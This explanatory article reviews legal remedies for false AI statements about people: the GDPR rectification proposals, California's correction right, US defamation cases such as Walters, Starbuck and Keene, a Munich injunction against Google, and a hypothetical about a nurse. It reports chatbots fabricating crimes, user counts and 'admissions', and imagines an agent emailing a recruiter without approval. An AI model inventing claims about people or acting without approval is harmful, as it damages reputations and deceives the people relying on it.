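In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems, subject to conditions. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information counts as personal only for an organization that could realistically identify the person. The narrower definition would make little difference to a memory entry tied to a named account, but companies might use it to argue that the GDPR doesn't cover model weights.

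The proposed change most likely to affect users would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A user who mainly wants evidence for a lawsuit might then be refused, so it would be wise for users to state in the request that they want to check and correct their data. The proposal would not change the accuracy principle or the right to rectification. PPC Land still listed it as a proposal in late May 2026.

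### California's right to correct

Since 2023, Californians have been able to ask larger businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. The business must make commercially reasonable efforts to do so, taking into account the nature of the information and the purpose of the processing, which resembles the European test. It has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45. State regulations allow it to delete the disputed information instead if deletion doesn't harm the consumer or the consumer agrees.

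California's definition of personal information is in some ways clearer than Europe's. It expressly includes inferences a business draws to profile someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. Since January 2025 it has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which makes an argument like the Hamburg authority's harder to sustain. But the law excludes much publicly available information, so it may not help someone like Olejnik correct a wrong list of publications.

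For an individual, the main weakness of California's law is enforcement. A Californian whose correction request fails can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, but can't sue under this law over a refusal, because it lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. A user in the EU can take the company to court over the same refusal.

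## Judging whether a false claim is defamation

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a person suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, communicated it to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm. The second requirement, called *publication*, rules out most complaints about what a chatbot tells its own user. If a chatbot tells a nurse that they once lost a job for stealing morphine, and nobody else reads the reply, the nurse's reputation doesn't change.

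In defamation law, a statement can count as published even if it reaches only one person besides the person it defames. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, legal scholar Eugene Volokh quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, which requires communication "intentionally or by a negligent act to one other than the person defamed". A personal letter, a phone call or a comment on a former employee's job record can therefore qualify, but an accusation made to someone's face with nobody else present does not.

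A false claim about a user could still reach another person in these ways:

- The chatbot gives the same answer to other people who ask about the user.
- A relative uses the same account and gets a reply that draws on the user's memory entries.
- A workplace assistant passes the claim to a manager or colleague.
- An *agent*, a system that carries out tasks such as sending email, puts the claim in a message it writes for the user.

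The three main US decisions so far, *Walters*, *Starbuck* and *Keene*, all concern answers that other people received, or may have received, when they asked about the plaintiff. None involved a shared account, a workplace assistant or an agent. The decisions therefore don't address memory errors, since a memory entry belongs to one account and strangers wouldn't normally see it. A claim that comes from the model itself can reach anyone. The murder story about Holmen would count as published if ChatGPT gave it to other accounts, as noyb says it did.

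Older rules give some guidance on the other routes. Under the Restatement, people who keep a defamatory note in a desk aren't liable if someone unexpectedly finds it, but they may be if they carelessly leave it where others can see it. A shared account could fit either case, because the company can't see who is typing but can easily foresee that families share devices. A workplace assistant's description of an employee to a manager resembles the comment on a job record, although some states don't treat statements between colleagues who need the information as publication. An agent's email clearly reaches someone else, so the dispute would be over who sent it.

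### Would a reader take it as fact?

Many false claims about users would not be defamatory even if other people saw them, because they don't damage anyone's reputation. Wrongly saying that someone likes golf is harmless, and so is calling them a ward manager, for most purposes. The morphine claim is different because it accuses the nurse of a crime.

A statement can be defamatory even if every detail in it is true of somebody. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes *Battle v. Microsoft*, a lawsuit over output that merged documents about two people with similar names. It contrasts that case with two newer lawsuits, in which the plaintiffs complain that AI summaries overstated allegations in real documents. Volokh counts those two as the eighth and ninth US lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output (Reason, *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*).

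The statement also has to come across as fact, and OpenAI won *Walters* partly on this point. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes how Frederick Riehl, a journalist, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by a gun rights group. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, and it replied that it couldn't open links. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary stating that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false.

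Riehl had read the claim, so the case didn't fail for lack of publication. But in May 2025 the Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. OpenAI's terms warned of errors, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't reach the internet and that its knowledge had a cutoff date, and he knew from experience that it sometimes made things up. The court also found no evidence of fault or harm, and gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), found no report of an appeal by mid-November 2026.

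In September 2026 a federal court in Illinois declined to apply the same reasoning to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Jimmy Keene, an author, had gone to prison for a drug conspiracy and then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. According to Volokh's account on Reason, Overviews in May and June 2025 described Keene as serving a life sentence, and one said it was for murdering three women. Relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of these Overviews.

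Google argued that every Overview carries a disclaimer and that readers could check the linked Wikipedia page, which contained none of the false claims. Judge Thomas Durkin didn't consider the disclaimer at this stage, because it wasn't in the complaint and test searches by Keene's lawyers showed none. Durkin also held that a link to correct information doesn't cure a false statement. Someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts, and a citation makes the summary look more reliable. The court considered such a search quite different from asking a chatbot to produce a document after it has warned that it can't.

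Keene can pursue his claims over three of the four Overviews, but not over the one that stated he "was convicted of drug trafficking". He had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs, though his record no longer includes the conviction.

### Can a disclaimer protect the company?

Volokh argued against the disclaimer defence before any of these rulings, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*. He wrote that a newspaper can't accuse a man of child abuse and escape liability by adding "though be warned that this might be inaccurate". A person who repeats a rumour can be liable even if they call it a rumour. Labelling the text as fiction might work, because readers would then see no factual claim, but AI companies advertise their products as generally reliable.

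This is a good answer to a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, but a weaker one to the decision in *Walters*, which relied on specific warnings in the conversation and on a reader who knew not to believe the claim. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, says that if disclaimers alone were enough, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless. It also says *Walters* was such a weak case that other courts can learn only a limited amount from it.

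The later rulings don't establish that disclaimers protect chatbots but not search summaries. *Starbuck* concerns chatbots, and the Delaware court refused to consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of what they said and who had seen them. *Walters* was decided after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas in *Starbuck* and *Keene* the courts were deciding whether to dismiss the cases at the start. Google may still use its disclaimers successfully later.

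When the false claim is about the user, the company could also argue that the user agreed to accept the risk of errors. Volokh notes that users who accept a chatbot's terms can't give up the rights of other people it defames, but the nurse is both the user and the person defamed. None of the three plaintiffs sued over answers in his own account that the company drew from stored memory, so these rulings don't test the argument. But someone who receives an email from the nurse's agent may never have seen any warning.

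### Who saw the answers about Starbuck?

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 outputs from its AI tools, dated between 14 August and 17 October of that year. They included accusations of sexual assault, a fictitious criminal record, and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google did not claim that any of the outputs were true.

It argued instead that Starbuck had not identified who received them. If he had typed all the questions himself and nobody else had seen the answers, there would be no publication. In response, Starbuck relied on these allegations:

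- His children and colleagues had received the statements.
- A woman had asked him whether the assault allegations in an AI answer were true.
- Another person had believed, on the basis of an AI answer, that he took part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol.
- Google's AI had itself reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

On 24 July 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) let the case go ahead, although Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly produced falsehoods about him. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks whether success is possible, not whether it is probable. Adams considered it possible that the AI keeps track of users, had counted correctly and had not been manipulated by Starbuck. The court therefore had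 to infer that Starbuck was not the only person who received the falsehoods.

The figure is almost useless as evidence of how many people saw the claims, because a chatbot normally has no count of what it has told other users and can make up a seven-digit number as easily as it can make up a criminal record. Adams warned that Starbuck may find publication hard to prove. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that the two people who had approached him would eventually have to give their names and testify. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can ask for them in *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material.

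The court therefore did not decide whether Google is liable. For this motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory, so the court didn't have to rule on that. But Adams rejected one part of Google's argument from *Walters*, that a plaintiff must show that a reader believed the statement. In Delaware, it is enough that a reader would understand its defamatory meaning.

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar claims from its chatbot. They settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed amount, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations, according to 報新聞. The settlement produced no ruling on publication.

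### What the company knew

How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who they are. A private person generally has to show at least *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. At trial, the public figure must prove this with clear and convincing evidence. Most chatbot users are private people, so the lower standard would apply to them.

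Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. According to commentary on Goldman's blog, a dominant company may always meet a standard that it largely sets itself.

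Someone suing over a false memory entry could point to a more specific precaution. Zhan and colleagues sharply reduced source errors just by adding an instruction to preserve who had said what, and the plaintiff could ask why the company hadn't done the same. But one research result doesn't establish what careful companies normally do, so the plaintiff would probably still need an expert.

A complaint to the company, known as *notice*, can make fault much easier to prove. In an October 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh explains that the company, not the AI, has to know about the false statements. If Google's staff and lawyers knew about them and Google kept publishing them, that might be enough for actual malice. In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, he says more generally that a company that learns its software regularly produces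 a specific falsehood about someone should take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it. He also argues that private people should be able to recover proven losses caused by negligent design.

Starbuck complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and corresponded with a Google employee. He also sent two notices to Google's legal department, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 outputs. The court hadn't seen these notices and didn't know which statements they listed, but it accepted that they might have covered all 22 and reached the people responsible. To win, Starbuck will have to prove that particular people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He also relies on a chatbot's "admission" that Google had engineered it to harm him, but this is no better as evidence than the chatbot's user count.

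Keene complained three times, and according to his lawsuit Google apologised each time. Walters never asked for a correction, which also made him ineligible for *punitive damages* (extra money meant to punish the defendant), because Georgia law requires such a request first.

A user who corrects a false claim only in the chat has probably told no one at the company. It is safer to write to the company, quote the exact statement, say why it is false, attach the conversation and keep proof of delivery. A rectification request under the GDPR can also serve as notice. Notice about a memory entry should be harder to ignore than notice about a model's general behaviour, because the company can find the text and delete it.

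### Proving harm

Even a published falsehood may cause no measurable damage. Walters admitted under questioning that he had suffered none. He argued that the court should presume harm because the false claim was that he had committed a crime, but the court held that his admission rebutted the presumption.

Delaware presumes harm for certain kinds of accusation, while Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of harm. Adams didn't have to choose between the two rules, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as harm and Starbuck had described his fear of attacks on his family. This doesn't help a user who was the only person to read the statement, because distress can't replace publication to someone else.

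The best evidence of harm is a decision that someone made because of the false claim. Harvard law professor John Goldberg compares two private people in a review that Volokh reproduces in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*. A prospective employer rejects the first person after asking an AI about them and getting a defamatory answer. The second learns from a friend that a certain question produces such an answer, but doesn't know who else has seen it. Goldberg thinks the first has a strong case and the second would struggle to win. He adds that a prominent disclaimer may make judges and juries doubt that the answer caused the harm, even if it doesn't defeat the lawsuit.

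A company can sometimes point to lost customers as evidence of harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company. Customers then cancelled contracts, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, and the company seeks over $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court. As of mid-November, news reports showed no ruling on the merits.

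### The Munich injunction

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich went further than any of these American rulings and ordered Google to stop making a series of false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). Each violation can cost Google up to 250,000 euros.

In January 2026, a search for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an Overview that began by answering yes. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies. None of the pages Google cited made that connection, and the first, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publisher.

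Under German law, a search engine that lists other people's pages is only indirectly responsible for them and has to act once someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an Overview is different because Google's AI selects, structures and evaluates the material in its own words, so the result is Google's own statement. It mattered especially to the court that the AI had added claims found in none of the sources. The publisher therefore couldn't have sued the websites over those claims.

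Google replied that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a false statement isn't acceptable just because readers could disprove it with further research. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every Overview.

The publisher had notified Google on 2 February by letter and email. Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the publisher submitted the complaint again through an online form. Eight days later a similar text still appeared. Google had replaced it by the time of the hearing, but the court found that the claims could return. Because the publisher had reported the statement, the court didn't decide whether Google has to check such a statement only after someone reports it.

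The publisher won only in part. The court refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency because it considered the claim too mild to require Google to prove it true, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court also refused to ban a sentence that appeared in neither Overview.

The order is preliminary. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google planned to appeal and called the errors specific and narrow. The copy of the judgment in Bavaria's legal database lists no appeal decision. Other German courts may disagree about whose words an Overview contains. Beckmann (2026) reports that four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court described Google as merely providing the technical means to present other people's content. The Berlin case was about perfume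 trademarks, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich decision.

The Munich ruling is easier on plaintiffs than US law, because they can get an order to stop without proving fault. Volokh thinks a US court would otherwise analyse the case in much the same way, but would be less willing to grant a temporary injunction. In the US, Section 230 protects websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that this protection doesn't cover text an AI generates.

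The Munich case also concerned companies and a search page that anyone could open. It doesn't show that a German court would treat a reply in a private chat the same way.

### Claims that need no audience

A user who alone saw a false claim may be able to sue on some other basis, but each has its own obstacle.

*False light* covers false statements that distress a person without damaging their reputation, but it requires a much larger audience than defamation. The plaintiff has to show that the statement reached the public, or so many people that it was almost certain to become public knowledge. A private chat fails this test, and so would an email to one employer. Some states don't recognise false light. A claim for disclosure of private facts doesn't fit either, because it also requires publicity and concerns true information.

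A user can claim negligence even if nobody else saw the false statement, and the claim fits best when the statement leads to physical injury. Suppose a chatbot's memory wrongly states that the user has no penicillin allergy, and the user takes medicine on its advice. The user could argue that the company failed to take reasonable care. Volokh calls the law on such falsehoods unclear in *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. He cites a federal appeals court that rejected, partly on free speech grounds, a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that allegedly contained errors about deadly species. But the court left room for claims over deliberate or malicious falsehoods. Volokh suggests that an AI company might be liable if it has been told that its program produces a dangerous falsehood and refuses to block it.

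A pending lawsuit may give a clearer answer. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the lungs), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He is suing over what ChatGPT told him, so it doesn't matter whether anyone else read it. Negligence is much less useful to someone who was only upset or lost money, because US courts generally restrict such claims when there is no physical injury.

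A user whose only harm is distress could allege *intentional infliction of emotional distress*. This claim usually requires extreme and outrageous conduct, intent or recklessness, and severe distress. A single false memory entry would almost never qualify. The claim would be more plausible if a chatbot kept telling a parent that their living child had died, and the company ignored repeated complaints. Many states also allow claims for negligently caused distress, but often only if the plaintiff was in physical danger or had a special relationship with the defendant.

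Under consumer protection law, the user would instead sue over what the company promised about its product, such as a statement that deleting a memory makes the chatbot forget it. If the chatbot kept using the memory, the promise might be deceptive. But many state laws require a financial loss, which for most users would be no more than the subscription fee, so a complaint to a regulator may be more practical.

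### One false memory in three settings

Suppose the nurse asked a chatbot how to support a colleague who had lost a job for stealing morphine, and the system stored "User lost a nursing job for stealing morphine." The stored statement is false, accuses the nurse of a crime and could end the nurse's career. In the first setting, the nurse asks for interview advice and the chatbot suggests how to explain the theft. In the second, the nurse's brother uses the family's shared account to plan a birthday speech, and the chatbot advises him not to mention the theft. In the third, the nurse's agent emails a recruiter and gives the theft as the reason for a gap in the nurse's career.

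| | Private chat | Shared family account | Email sent by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would the reader take it as fact?** | The nurse knows it is false | The brother might | The recruiter probably would |
| **Publication** | No | Probably, if the company could foresee sharing | Probably, unless the nurse counts as the sender |
| **Fault** | Makes no difference without publication | Negligence, easier to prove after notice | The same, and perhaps the lack of an approval step |
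| **Harm** | Distress only | Small, unless the brother believes it or tells others | A lost interview |
| **Defamation claim** | Fails | Weak | Plausible |

The private chat isn't enough for defamation, even if the nurse has complained to the company several times. Showing a friend a screenshot doesn't change this, because the nurse would then be the one who communicated the claim. But the nurse has found the error early and can delete the entry and write to the company, so that the company already has notice if the claim is published later.

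The shared-account case depends heavily on what the brother knows. If he knows that the nurse never lost a job, a court that followed *Walters* would probably reject the nurse's defamation claim. A Delaware court wouldn't require him to believe the chatbot's statement, but the nurse would still struggle to show much harm. If the company's terms forbid sharing an account, the company could argue that it had no reason to expect another reader. The nurse could respond that it knows families share accounts anyway.

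The email is the strongest case because it resembles Goldberg's example of the rejected job application. The recruiter has seen no disclaimer and has good reason to believe an admission that seems to come from the nurse. The company's best defence is that the nurse sent the email, using its software. Under the Restatement, people who pass on a defamatory statement about themselves usually can't hold its author liable, unless they didn't realise what they were passing on and the author could expect them to pass it on. The exception would fit a nurse whose agent sent the email without showing it to them. A nurse who had read and approved the draft would have a much weaker claim.

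To pursue the claim, the nurse would need the sent email, the memory entry, the conversation about the colleague, any earlier complaint to the company, and the agent's log showing whether anyone approved the draft. A message from the recruiter giving the alleged theft as the reason for cancelling the interview would be the best evidence of harm.
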